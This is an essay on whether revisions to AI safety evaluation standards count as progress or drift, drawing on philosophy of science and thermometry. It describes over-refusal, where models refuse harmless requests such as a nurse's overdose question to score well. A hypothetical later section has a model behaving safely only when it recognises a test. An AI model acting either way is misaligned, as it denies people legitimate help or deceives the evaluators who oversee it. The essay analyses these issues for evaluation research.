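# Whether a change in AI safety evaluation standards is improvement or drift

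## What can change when a safety evaluation standard is revised?

An AI safety evaluation standard is the set of rules a developer or outside evaluator uses to judge whether an AI model is safe. It covers what they measure, which test they use, how they score the answers, what threshold they set, and what they do once a model crosses it. Developers and evaluators revise all of these parts. Some of the new versions are only different, not better, and it is hard to tell which, because people tend to judge a new version by criteria introduced with it.

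### From a test score to a release decision

Most of the numbers in AI safety evaluation come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that let people compare models under the same conditions. HarmBench, for example, consists of harmful requests, and a second language model checks whether the model under test refused them. For *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues collected answers from 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. These benchmarks measure different kinds of safety. Several reward refusals of harmful requests, one rewards answers to harmless requests that look harmful, and one rewards truthfulness. A single underlying ability explained 47% of the variation between models, and it took three to explain 77%.

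A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer promises extra safeguards. An ability may be dangerous because people could misuse it or because they could lose control of the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity, and for AI self-improvement. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic technical background) meaningful help in making a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. One way for it to reach Critical is to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have them during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

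A safety framework is the published policy in which a developer states its thresholds, its evaluations and what it will do with the results. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, counts twelve developers that have published one, under names such as Responsible Scaling Policy, Preparedness Framework and Frontier Safety Framework. These frameworks are no longer purely voluntary. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to keep a framework and to send each update to the EU's AI Office. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks, and to publish the new text with a justification within thirty days of any material modification.

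At OpenAI, a model's release depends on several people's decisions as well as its evaluation scores. Staff run evaluations meant to show when a model may have reached a threshold. The thresholds are written in words and the results are mostly numbers, so someone has to judge whether the results meet a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages (research, internal deployment, external deployment), with a safety review before a model may advance.

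*Path to Astra*, published by OpenAI on 1 September 2026, concluded that the company's model Astra met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards. On 5 November, OpenAI released a second model with that rating, but only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Meeting the threshold changed the terms of release but did not rule it out. The threshold itself may also change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework that sets it.

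For some years developers relied on a simpler argument. Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, says in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that labs implicitly treated low scores on tests of dangerous knowledge as grounds for release, since a model that fails a biology test is unlikely to be able to help anyone build a bioweapon. This argument no longer applies once models pass the tests, and by September 2024 OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on a set of questions about fixing errors in laboratory instructions, where human experts with internet access scored about 79%.

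### Five kinds of revision

A revision can correct errors in a test, replace its tasks, redefine what it measures, move the threshold, or change the consequences of crossing it.

A revision can correct errors in an evaluation, as happened with WorkBench, a benchmark of 690 office tasks for AI agents. One task told the agent to push a meeting back by two hours, but also said that no meeting may end after 6 p.m. The moved meeting would have ended at 6:30 p.m., so an agent that rightly refused was marked wrong. In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) fixed this and similar faults, then ran GPT-4 on both versions. Its score rose from 49% to 57% with no change to the model. An evaluator can rescore the old answers if a repair leaves the question and the facts unchanged, as *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) points out. But if the repair gives the model information it previously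 lacked, the model has to answer again, and the correction starts to become a new task.

Replacing tasks means keeping the aim of a test but changing its questions. Test builders do this when models reach the maximum score or may have seen the answers. WorkBench and its answer key have been public since 2024, and Styles and Miller admit that they cannot cleanly separate real gains from memorisation. They suggest using unpublished tasks in the next version, which would still measure how well an agent does office work.

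Sometimes the aim changes as well. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) give the example of "crashworthiness" in cars, which European regulation widened to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. The same car could then score worse than before. AI evaluators have been making a comparable change. They used to test whether a model could do something dangerous, and a low score was an argument that the model was safe. Since that argument began to fail, more of them test whether the model could do so despite the safeguards around it, which tests the safeguards as much as the model.

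Changing a threshold can change how a model is classified without changing the tests or any scores. Under one of OpenAI's 2025 indicators, a model is Critical for self-improvement if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. If OpenAI were to change "a fifth" to "a tenth", a model that sped up research sevenfold for several months would no longer be Critical under this indicator.

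A revision can change the consequence of crossing a threshold without moving the threshold. The same framework commits OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. If "halt" became "inform the board", every model would keep its rating, but OpenAI would have to do much less about a Critical one. Readers who look only at thresholds will miss an edit like this. Zhu uses a broader test, treating a change to a commitment as material if it alters the scope, the threshold or trigger, the responsible actor, the strength of the obligation, the extent of disclosure, or the consequence.

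Real revisions often mix these kinds, and the label can depend on what people took the old test to be for.

### Two versions, two winners

In a hypothetical example, version 1 of a safety benchmark consists of single harmful requests, and the score is the share that a model refuses. Version 2 consists of long conversations in which a user keeps pressing for the same kind of help, and the score is the share in which the model refuses throughout.

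| | Version 1 (single requests) | Version 2 (long conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 60% |
| Model B | 90% | 75% |

Model A is safer on Version 1, but model B is safer on Version 2. If the benchmark was always meant to measure resistance to misuse, the evaluator has replaced the tasks, but if it was meant to measure refusal of single requests, the evaluator has redefined what the benchmark measures.

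We can't tell from the scores which version to trust. A defender of Version 1 can argue that long conversations test memory and attention as well as refusal, so A may have scored lower on Version 2 because it lost track of the conversation. A defender of Version 2 can argue just as plausibly that A scored well on Version 1 because it has learned to spot bluntly worded requests, and that people who really want harmful help don't give up after one refusal. Both explanations fit all four scores. The wider gap on Version 2 doesn't settle the question, since a test can separate models sharply on something unrelated to safety. A is the same model in both tests, so its drop from 95% to 60% doesn't mean it got worse.

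A milder version of this happens with real models. In *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 715 single messages and 100 four-turn conversations about risks to Chinese teenagers. InternLM2.5-20B came first on single messages and third on conversations, while GLM-4-32B came sixth on single messages and first on conversations. The two rankings were broadly similar, with a correlation of 0.73 (a value of 1 would mean the same order). Because the two tracks contain different items, Wang and colleagues don't treat the gap between them as the effect of adding turns. They report both results side by side, but a developer who needs one pass mark for a release has to choose between them.

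Records of real misuse could give a reason to move from Version 1 to Version 2. Suppose the developer's records show that in most cases where users got harmful help, they got it after the fifth message. Defenders of both versions wanted to know which model would give real users harmful help less often, so both can accept the records as relevant, and the developer could collect them without assuming that either version was right. "Prefer the test that better predicts harmful help in actual use" is then a neutral standard, meaning one that supporters of both versions can accept and that presupposes neither.

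From here on, a change of standard counts as an improvement if it is supported by reasons that do not assume the new standard is right. Without such reasons it counts as drift, whether or not anyone intended it. Suppose the developer has no misuse records and says Version 2 is better because it exposes weaknesses in model A that Version 1 missed. If "weakness" only means a low score on Version 2, the argument is circular. The developer may be sincere, and Version 2 may be the better test, but the change is drift until someone gives a reason that does not assume Version 2 is right.

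Motives don't settle the matter either. The maker of model B might push for Version 2 because B wins on it. If the misuse records support Version 2 anyway, the change is an improvement with a self-interested sponsor. (All of this assumes that neutral standards can be found at all, which relativists about standards deny: they hold that a judgement of progress is only ever relative to some standard, and that no standard is better justified than its rivals.)

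### Drift can run in either direction

Whether a revision makes a standard stronger or weaker is separate from whether the revision is justified, so using "drift" to mean that standards are slipping confuses the two. One can mark each commitment in a framework as stronger or weaker, as Zhu does, and still not know whether there was a good reason for any of the changes.

Loosening a rule can be the right change. WorkBench had 56 tasks in which the agent plots a chart from a given date onwards. The answer key ended the chart on the last day with data. An agent that ended it one day later, on the sandbox's current date, drew the same chart but failed because the file name was different. Styles and Miller now accept both end dates, so more answers pass, and supporters of the old rule would be unlikely to object.

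A stricter safety standard can be unjustified. A model can get a perfect refusal score by refusing everything, including harmless requests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models which did well on two benchmarks of harmful requests tended to do badly on a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. This pattern across 134 models does not prove that making a particular model stricter will make it less helpful. But if a developer raises its pass mark for refusals from 90% to 99%, giving no reason except that higher is safer, more models will probably refuse to answer a nurse who asks about overdoses. Safety and usefulness are also different things. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) reports a rank correlation between them of 0.49 after the first message of a conversation, and 0.24 in conversations where the user went on to explain that the purpose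 was harmless.

A revision can also change the threshold at which a model needs safeguards. A developer that lowers the threshold will put safeguards on more models, including some that pose no serious danger, which leaves less time for the models that do. The lower threshold is stricter, but whether it is worth the lost time depends on evidence about the danger.

### Judgements about harm

Safety benchmarks are harder to revise without making value judgments than capability benchmarks. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 safety benchmarks, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) call capability benchmarks descriptive and safety benchmarks normative. GPT-5 is more coherent and knowledgeable than GPT-2, the far weaker model OpenAI released in 2019, but one might rank it lower on safety because it could help with weapon design and GPT-2 could not. The same knowledge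 of chemistry that makes GPT-5 risky also makes it a good tutor. Judging it better or worse overall requires weighing that risk against that benefit, and test scores don't determine how much weight each should get.

A revision to a hate speech benchmark might stop penalising a slur when members of the group it targets use it among themselves. Yu and colleagues note that who speaks and who is addressed are essential to whether a remark is harmful at all. People who disagree about such a revision have no proof to check, whereas two people who disagree about the answer key of a mathematics benchmark can go through the proof, and normally one of them gives way. Capability tests also raise disputes about what they measure, but Yu and colleagues regard those as bounded. For judgements of harm, they ask benchmark builders to state whose values they relied on, whether those of experts, policy documents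 or the communities affected, and to acknowledge where that choice is contested.

The list of harms is such a choice. The first of the ten risk areas in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues covers national identity and historical culture. A team in another country might well leave it out of a test for teenagers. Dropping it could change how the 13 models rank, and no further testing of those models would show whether dropping it was right. Widening crashworthiness to cover pedestrians was also such a choice. Regulators could learn from accident statistics how many pedestrians died, but not whether a "safe" car should be safe for people outside it.

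The misuse records in the invented example have the same limit. They can show how often long conversations end in harmful help, but not how many insults are as bad as one set of instructions for a nerve agent. If Version 2 also gave more weight to weapons and less to insults, defenders of the two versions could agree on every entry in the records and still disagree about which model is safer.

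## Must something stay fixed for a change of standards to be progress?

We could use misuse records to choose between the two versions of the invented benchmark because the test changed while the rule for choosing a test stayed the same. Since the 1960s, philosophers of science have argued about whether a change of standards can count as progress only if something like this rule stays fixed.

Universalists say that something must stay fixed. They think some standards of good science hold at all times, and that science has progressed because scientists have met those standards better and better. Relativists think a change may be progress by the new standards and decline by the old ones, and that there is no further fact about which it really is. Other philosophers have looked for a position in between, which would allow any standard to change as long as there is a good reason to change it.

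The standards they argue about are rules for judging scientific theories, such as "prefer the theory that predicts more accurately". People who revise a rule for testing AI models face the same difficulty, since they have to appeal to some rule to defend the new one.

### Kuhn's shared values

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, started the modern argument with *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He described long periods in which the scientists in a field share a paradigm, a set of theories and model achievements on which they build their research. They work on the puzzles that the paradigm raises, and if their failures to solve some of them are severe and persistent enough, the field enters a crisis. Even then, scientists don't give up the paradigm until they have another to replace it, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Change* explains.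 Kuhn called the replacement a revolution.

Scientists also take many of their standards from the paradigm, which is a problem for claims of progress. *The Relativistic Legacy of Kuhn and Feyerabend* says that in Kuhn's book these standards include the paradigm's basic laws, its procedures for using instruments, and its assumptions about what the world is made of. A new paradigm brings new standards, and scientists can't use either set to choose between the paradigms without favouring one side. In *Rationality and Paradigm Change in Science*, McMullin quotes Kuhn describing such a debate: "Each group uses its own paradigm to argue in that paradigm's defense." The argument for Version 2 of the benchmark is circular in the same way.

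Kuhn also held that successive paradigms are incommensurable, a word from mathematics for quantities that have no common measure. At first he applied it to standards, perception and meaning, and later only to meaning. Before Copernicus, astronomers counted the Sun and the Moon as planets but not the Earth. Afterwards the Earth was a planet and the Sun wasn't, so "planet" in an old text has no exact translation into the new vocabulary. Kuhn insisted that people can still compare such theories. In his later work he held that translation fails only for small groups of terms that depend on one another for their meaning, so the two sides still share plenty of language to argue in.

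Not every scientific revolution changes the standards, and McMullin sorts Kuhn's examples by how deep they go. The discovery of X-rays changed what physicists expected from their cathode-ray equipment, but nobody disputed how to test whether the rays were real. When chemists gave up phlogiston (a substance that burning bodies supposedly released) for oxygen, Priestley and Lavoisier disagreed but applied much the same criteria, though they may have weighted them differently. The move from Aristotle's physics to Newton's ran much deeper and took a century and a half. Galileo's followers used measurement, mathematics and idealised cases in ways that Aristotelians thought illegitimate, so the two camps also disagreed about how to settle their dispute.

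The corrections to WorkBench's answer key were shallow by this measure. An evaluator makes a deeper change by asking whether a model's safeguards hold instead of what the model can do, though people who favor either question would still accept much of the same evidence.

Many critics read Kuhn's book as saying that the choice between paradigms is irrational. He answered them in a 1970 postscript and again in a 1977 essay, *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, which names five characteristics of a good theory. The theory should be accurate, so that its predictions match what people observe. It should be consistent, both internally and with other accepted theories. It should have broad scope, explaining more than the facts its inventor had in mind. It should also be simple, and it should be fruitful, leading scientists to new phenomena or to connections they hadn't noticed. Kuhn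 calls these and similar criteria "the shared basis for theory choice".

The five values guide a scientist's choice of theory but don't determine it. Two scientists may understand the same value differently, and one theory may be more accurate while its rival is simpler. In *The Problem of Rational Theory-Choice*, the philosopher Howard Sankey illustrates this with early twentieth-century geology. One geologist accepts that the continents drift, because drift explains where species live, why rocks match across oceans and what ancient climates were like. A second objects that nobody knows of a mechanism that could move a continent, and prefers explanations that use only processes geologists can observe, such as erosion. A third thinks the Earth is cooling and shrinking, because that would explain mountains as wrinkles in its crust. Each can defend the choice by a respectable criterion. Sankey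 considers this a rational disagreement on objective grounds, and nobody has a formula for settling it.

Kuhn is closer to the universalists than his reputation suggests. McMullin quotes him as calling accuracy, scope and fruitfulness "permanent attributes of science", as long as the list stays short and the wording vague. But values this vague leave room for disagreement. Defenders of both benchmark versions can value simplicity and scope and still want different tests, because single requests make the simpler test and long conversations cover more of what users do.

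Two people can legitimately hold opposed values, but if they disagree about a fact, at least one of them is wrong. *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* therefore objects that calling accuracy a value makes it sound optional for scientists. Whether a criterion helps scientists get what they want from a theory looks more like a question of fact.

Paul Feyerabend went further than Kuhn. In *Against Method* (1975) he argued that scientists have at some point broken every rule of scientific method, and that in many cases they were right to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality* gives his example of Galileo, who on Feyerabend's account won people over to a new kind of science partly through rhetorical deception. Feyerabend meant his slogan "anything goes" as a taunt to people who insist on a single rule that holds in all circumstances, because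 no other rule would qualify. He was not claiming that there are no rules. Rules with exceptions are still rules, and Sankey adds that a scientist who breaks one needs a good reason. But if every rule has exceptions, it is hard to say which rule we should use to judge whether the reason was good.

### Worrall's argument for a fixed core

The philosopher John Worrall put the universalist case in 1988, in a review of a book by Larry Laudan. In *Science and Values* (1984), Laudan had argued that scientists can have good reasons to change their theories, their methods and even their aims. Worrall replied that this position "collapses into relativism". Sankey (1996), in *Normative naturalism and the challenge of relativism*, quotes the exchange at length and draws out an assumption that Worrall leaves largely unstated. With that assumption added, the argument runs as follows:

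1. To show that a change was progress, and not just that we like the result, we need a viewpoint that doesn't depend on our own local standards.
2. Only principles of evaluation that stay fixed through the change can give us such a viewpoint.
3. If Laudan is right, no principle of evaluation stays fixed.
4. So if Laudan is right, we can claim progress only relative to the standards we happen to hold now.

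Worrall finds this result unacceptable and concludes that some core of principles must have stayed the same throughout the history of science. Suppose a developer replaces its tests, scoring and thresholds every year. By the latest standards, its models are always safer than before. A critic who preferred the standards of three years ago says the models are getting worse. If nothing has stayed fixed, then on Worrall's argument neither the developer nor the critic is mistaken.

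Laudan did not accept that premise 3 described his view. He claimed that scientists had abandoned or altered some central principles, and he saw no grounds for treating any rule as immune to revision in principle. Even if every rule could change, some may not have changed, and any single revision may leave much unchanged.

This also makes premise 2 look less secure. Suppose a field starts with rules A and B, replaces A with C, and later replaces B with D. People before and after the first change can judge it by B, and people before and after the second can judge that one by C, yet no rule lasts from beginning to end. A universalist can answer that we can still compare the last stage with the first only by trusting each step in turn. But a rule that held through one particular revision may be enough for somebody who has to judge that revision.

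Laudan's main reply, published in 1989, was that keeping standards fixed does nothing to justify them. A relativist, who denies that our standards have any justification that doesn't beg the question, will challenge old standards as readily as new ones. Astrologers who still cast horoscopes by Ptolemy's rules follow a standard that has stayed fixed for almost two thousand years, and nobody takes that as evidence for the horoscopes. Laudan called the appeal to unchanging methods "a laughably feeble response to the relativist's demand". To answer the relativist, we have to show that our present methods are better than the alternatives, and it makes no difference whether scientists three centuries ago used the same ones.

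Laudan is right that constancy isn't enough to justify a standard, but Worrall had claimed that constancy is necessary for objective progress. To answer him, Laudan has to explain how a changed method can be better justified than the one it replaced without appealing to a permanent principle.

### Facts, methods and aims that correct one another

In what Laudan calls the hierarchical model, scientists settle disagreements about facts by appeal to shared methods, and disagreements about methods by asking which method best serves their shared aims. If they disagree about aims, they have nothing higher to appeal to. Laudan thought this model left out most of the ways that facts, methods and aims bear on one another. Cíntora (1999), in *Critical Comments on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Aims*, stresses that Laudan wanted to avoid relativism, and that this requires people to be able to judge aims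 as rationally as they judge theories and methods.

Laudan proposed replacing the hierarchy with a reticulated, or net-like, model, in which scientists can use what they know at any level to correct any other. They may learn from a factual discovery that a method doesn't deliver what they thought, or from the methods available to them that an aim is out of reach. If they adopt a new aim, they may need new methods. Some parts stay fixed while scientists revise another, but no part has to stay fixed permanently.

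His main test for an aim is whether anyone could achieve it. He says it makes no sense, for example, to aim to be in two places at once. More controversially, he rejects true theories about the world as a goal, because even scientists who had reached it couldn't know that they had. A safety evaluator might apply the same test to the aim of proving that no user will ever get harmful help from a model. No finite number of trials could prove this, so the evaluator would do better to estimate how often users get such help. The evaluator would then have a reason for changing the aim other than fashion.

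The other half of Laudan's answer is a theory of what a method is, which he called normative naturalism. Methodological rules look like commands, but Laudan rewrites every one in the form "if you want e, do m". For instance, the philosopher Karl Popper told scientists to avoid ad hoc hypotheses, meaning assumptions they add only to save a theory from a failed prediction. His rule becomes "if you want very risky theories, avoid ad hoc hypotheses". In this form, a rule is a claim that doing m is a good way to get e, which people can test against evidence. The evidence must compare m with its rivals, because the rule is a poor one if some other method n would achieve e better.

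To get from evidence about the past to advice about the future, Laudan needs one more principle. He labels it R1:

> If doing m has consistently promoted aim e, and doing n instead has failed to, we should expect the rule "if you want e, do m" to promote e better in future than the rule "if you want e, do n".

Sankey thinks this answers Worrall's original argument. We don't need a method that scientists have always used. If the evidence shows that our current methods for choosing theories serve our aims more reliably than earlier methods did, we can call the change progress and give a reason that anyone with the same aims ought to accept, though the argument depends heavily on the aims being shared.

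### What the placebo effect changed

Drug trials show how a discovery can change a method. Suppose 60 out of 100 patients improve after taking a new drug, compared with 40 out of 100 untreated patients. The drug appears to account for the 20 additional improvements. Then researchers learn about the placebo effect, in which patients who believe they are being treated often feel better even if their pill contains no drug. They give dummy pills to another 100 patients, and 55 improve. The researchers now attribute 5 of the 20 additional improvements to the drug and the other 15 to belief.

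So researchers start to run single-blind trials, in which patients don't know whether they have the drug or a placebo. This helps, but the doctors still know. They may be more encouraging with patients on the drug, or record their progress more generously, so expectations can still affect the results. In a double-blind trial, neither patients nor doctors know. Sankey's paper on theory choice uses single-blind trials as an example of a criterion that scientists found deficient in light of the placebo effect.

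The case fits Laudan's view well. Researchers had the same aim throughout, to find out whether a drug works. They changed the rule because they learned that beliefs can affect how patients feel and what doctors write down. They couldn't have worked out the new rule by logic alone, because blinding would be pointless if beliefs had no such effect.

Universalists have a good answer, though. All these trials follow a more general principle, that one should test a hypothesis against plausible rival explanations. The early researchers accepted it too, and they included an untreated group because some patients recover without treatment. The placebo effect gave researchers another rival explanation to rule out. On this account, scientists kept the same principle and discovered a new way to follow it.

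Abímbólá (2006), in *Rationality and Methodological Change*, distinguishes broad and narrow senses of methodology. In the broad sense, it consists of rules that rest on particular beliefs about the world, such as "look for mechanical explanations of light", and scientists drop these rules when they drop the beliefs. In the narrow sense, it consists of more formal principles for weighing evidence, such as that genuine predictive success is a special merit in a theory, or that a new theory must eventually explain whatever its rival explained. Scientists have to look at the facts to apply such a principle, but that doesn't mean its authority comes from those facts. Abímbólá's doctoral thesis, *Scientific rationality and methodological change* (1994), had already argued that philosophers like Laudan had produced no convincing example of radical methodological change.

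Part of this dispute is about words. Laudan can call "use double-blind trials" a new method, while a universalist can reserve the word "method" for the older principle "test against plausible rivals." The real disagreement is over whether evidence could ever overturn the general principle, and drug trials can't settle that because nobody was questioning it. The principle's generality also limits its use. Researchers accepted it for years without running blinded trials, because they had no reason to suspect the rival explanation that blinding rules out.

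The trials count against one simple kind of relativism, on which people are rational as long as they follow the standards of their time. Researchers who ran single-blind trials followed those standards, but their results gave weaker support than they believed. Sankey concludes more generally that we must distinguish the criteria scientists use from the criteria that really support a theory. AI evaluators can likewise follow accepted practice fully and still have poor evidence that a model is safe.

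### The regress

Worrall also replies that if Laudan wants a justification for every standard, he will never finish. If someone asks why we should trust double-blind trials, we can cite their record, but then they can ask why we should trust the record. Each answer invites another question, so we must go on forever, argue in a circle, or stop somewhere without a reason. Worrall recommends stopping. He says that if we are pressed hard enough, we must admit that we assert certain basic principles of rationality "dogmatically" (the quotation marks are his). He concedes that if this is relativism, then relativism wins, but he thinks the real danger is the person who denies that there are any fixed standards and sees no reason to give up his own.

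Laudan anticipated the regress and offered R1 to block it. But someone can ask for a justification of R1 as well. If we answer that it has worked well so far, we are using past success to show that past success is a guide to the future, which is the claim in question.

Laudan defends R1 on two grounds. The first is that philosophers of science of every school arguably assume it, so it can serve as common ground. The second is that it is a sound rule for learning from experience, and if it is unsound then so is every other general rule.

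Agreement among philosophers on R1 shows where an argument between them is likely to stop, but Sankey doesn't think it shows R1 to be true, since they could all be wrong. If two people both accept R1, they can go on to examine the record of the methods in dispute. Sankey defends R1 itself by arguing that to learn from experience just is to take what has happened as a guide to what will happen, so anyone who rejects R1 has given up on learning from experience. A determined sceptic will still object, and Laudan can refuse to engage with the argument. But working scientists don't look for any higher justification than the kind they use in science, and a naturalist sees no reason why philosophers should demand one.

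Sankey's verdict depends on separating three things that people in this debate call relativism:

- **Standards change, so progress is relative to the standards we hold now.** This doesn't follow, because a new method may be better justified than the old one.
- **Standards have no justification.** Normative naturalism supplies one, in the form of evidence that a method serves its aim.
- **Every justification runs out in the end, so all standards are equally arbitrary.** Sankey takes this to be a serious threat, and thinks that Laudan can resist it only by rejecting the sceptic's idea of what a justification must be.

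R1 has begun to resemble the fixed principle that Worrall wanted. Laudan himself says that it has promise as a "quasi-Archimedean standpoint". Sankey notes that R1 rests on the reliability of induction and so could turn out to be wrong, whereas Worrall's basic principles are where argument ends. This difference hardly matters in most practical disputes, because someone defending a new safety test seldom has to persuade a person who doubts that we can learn from experience.

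### Standards that conflict between communities

In *Normative Naturalism and Epistemic Relativism* (2006), the philosopher Karyn Freedman thinks that some relativism remains even if we set the sceptic aside. Under Laudan's rule, we should drop aims nobody can achieve. Freedman asks whether pursuing such an aim is always irrational or only irrational by our present standards. A naturalist who takes standards from the practice of science has to find the answer in that practice, and Laudan admits that scientists have abandoned aims for other reasons. Nor can he say that achievability is part of what "rational" means, because we don't ordinarily call people irrational for working to end poverty or eradicate all disease, even though they may never succeed.

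So the rule for judging aims is itself a standard that a community may or may not hold. Other communities might insist on aims with practical uses, or aims that somebody will fund. Within a community, people can still give good and bad reasons for a change, and an individual can be wrong about what the community's standards require. But if two communities have conflicting standards of rationality, Freedman sees no way to rank them overall. She considers this a small loss for a naturalist, who never believed in a standpoint outside all traditions. She may be right about a settled science, but the loss is bigger for AI safety, where developers, regulators and outside critics are all affected by the same release decision.

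Dudley Shapere, like Laudan, wanted to let everything change and still avoid relativism, and he focused on how people get from one set of standards to the next. On his view, as Abímbólá reports it, scientists may revise any standard in the light of their best beliefs. These beliefs must be successful (they solve the problems of their field), relevant to the subject, and free from specific doubt. The possibility of being false applies to all beliefs equally, so it gives no reason to drop a particular one. If each change had reasons of this kind, a chain of reasoning connects the old standards to the new, even if the two look nothing alike.

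His best-known example concerns what counts as observation. Astrophysicists said that they could directly observe the centre of the Sun, which lies under 400,000 miles of dense matter. Their detector was a 400,000-litre tank of cleaning fluid, 4,850 feet down a mine. Neutrinos from the Sun's core should turn chlorine atoms in the fluid into argon. Light from the core takes at least 100,000 years to reach the Sun's surface, and atoms scatter and alter it along the way, but neutrinos pass through almost unaffected. Physicists therefore had good reason to say that neutrinos gave them a direct view of the core and light did not, even though nobody saw anything in the everyday sense. They had extended the old standard of observation and could explain why at each step. When the tank failed to show the expected neutrinos, they had a specific reason to doubt some part of the theory.

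Shapere thought his account had no fixed principles, but Abímbólá disagrees. On Shapere's account, a change of standards is rational only if it meets the conditions of success, relevance and freedom from specific doubt, and only if a chain of reasoning links the old standards to the new. These requirements never change. If they could, Shapere would return to the relativism he wanted to escape.

### When a model recognises the test

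Suppose evaluators give an AI model 1,000 tasks in a simulated office and count how often it does something harmful, such as leaking a confidential file. The pass mark is 0.5%. The model does something harmful in three runs, or 0.3%, and passes. The evaluators then read its written reasoning and find that it recognised the test in 800 runs. All three harmful acts came from the other 200, where the rate was 1.5%. If recognising the test made no difference, the chance of all three falling there would be less than 1 in 100. The evaluators change the rules so that tests must look like ordinary work and a harmless run doesn't count if the model recognised it as a test. The model fails under the new rules because the 800 runs no longer count.

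A universalist like Worrall would say that the principle of testing against plausible rivals stays fixed. The old result seemed to show that the model was safe in ordinary use. It is now also plausible that the runs were clean because the model behaves well when it recognises a test, and the old rules did nothing to exclude this rival explanation. A defender of the old rules should accept this objection, since the tests were meant to show how the model behaves outside them too. The evaluators can make this argument as soon as they discover the problem, before the new rules have a track record. But the principle doesn't settle the details of the new rules. The evaluators might discard the runs in which the model recognised the test, disguise the tasks better, or do both. Discarding runs could also mislead them if the tasks the model recognised happened to offer it less temptation.

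For Laudan, the aim stays fixed, at least for now, and so does R1. The evaluators want to predict harm in ordinary use (e), and they have learned a fact that casts doubt on the old way of doing so (n). But to recommend the new way (m) by R1, they need a record in which m predicted harm and n failed to, and at first they have none. They could borrow the record of blinding in medicine, but whether a rule that works for patients also works for AI models is a further empirical question. To build their own record, they would have to find out how often models do harm in ordinary use without relying on the disputed tests. The makers of early thermometers, whose history the philosopher Hasok Chang has studied, faced a similar problem.

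Evaluators can always worry that a model is hiding something. That worry applies to every possible test, including the new one, so it is no reason to prefer one test to another. Shapere's condition requires a specific doubt, and the pattern in the 1,000 runs is a specific reason to doubt these results.

So the three philosophers can all call this revision an improvement, provided that the evaluators support the details with evidence as it comes in. They agree because everyone involved wants to know the same thing. Suppose instead that the developer wants the most accurate prediction of harm it can get, while a regulator wants tests that outsiders can inspect and repeat. Disguised tests work best if they stay secret, since developers might train later models on published ones, and the models would then recognise them. "If you want accurate prediction, keep the tests secret" and "if you want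 public checking, publish them" may both be true. Laudan's rules don't conflict, but the two parties can't use them to decide which aim to start from.

His test for aims doesn't help much either, because each aim is achievable by itself. If the parties can't fully achieve both, they can find out how much accuracy they lose for each test they publish, which might bring them closer to a compromise. Worrall thought such talk of the aims of science was "quite unsuited to settling methodological disputes", but his own principle applies equally well to secret tests and published ones. Freedman would not expect an overall ranking.

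Whether the facts can settle the dispute depends on why the regulator wants public tests. If it is because they catch dishonest developers, the two sides can check whether they do. The regulator may instead believe that people have a right to inspect the evidence behind a release, even if that makes the tests less accurate, and no record of how models behave can show that this belief is mistaken.

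## How can a measure improve when nothing independent can check it?

Evaluators who suspect that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test want to know how often it does harm the rest of the time. To find out, they need a measure they can trust, but they doubt the ones they have. The people who built the first thermometers had the same problem. To check a thermometer, they had to compare its readings with the true temperature, which they could not learn without a thermometer.

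The historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes how they made progress anyway in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). He calls their difficulty the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "to do with laws"). A set of lecture slides on the book, NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, breaks it into four steps:

1. We want to measure a quantity X, such as temperature.
2. We can't observe X directly, so we observe something else, Y, such as the height of a column of mercury.
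3. To get from Y to X, we need a law of the form X = f(Y).
4. To test the law, we would have to know both X and Y, and we don't know X.

For a safety evaluator, X might be how often a model would do harm in ordinary use, and Y its score on a benchmark.

### From touch to numbers

People first judged heat by touch. Later they used thermoscopes, tubes in which a fluid expands as it warms. A thermoscope has no numbers, so it shows which of two baths is hotter but not by how much.

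People could trust thermoscopes because the fluid mostly rose in things that felt hot and fell in things that felt cold. But they could then use a thermoscope to correct their sense of touch. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both into a lukewarm basin, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. The fluid in a thermoscope stays at the same height throughout the basin. Even someone who trusted only touch had a reason to accept this correction, since the same water felt different to each hand.

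To put numbers on the tube, an instrument maker needs fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. Early candidates listed in NYU's slides include melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory, and the hottest water in which a person can hold a hand still. Boiling water looked more promising, but in 1776 even the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on its boiling point, according to *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026). Differences in air pressure explained some of this. The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc found that dissolved air also mattered. After he spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the air, the water reached 112.2°C before boiling explosively.

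Scientists kept the boiling point but measured it in the steam instead of the water, at a standard pressure, and got much steadier readings. Around 1880 John Aitken discovered that this steadiness had depended on luck, because steam with no dust in it can cool below 100°C without condensing. Air is nearly always dusty enough to prevent this, and nobody had thought to filter it.

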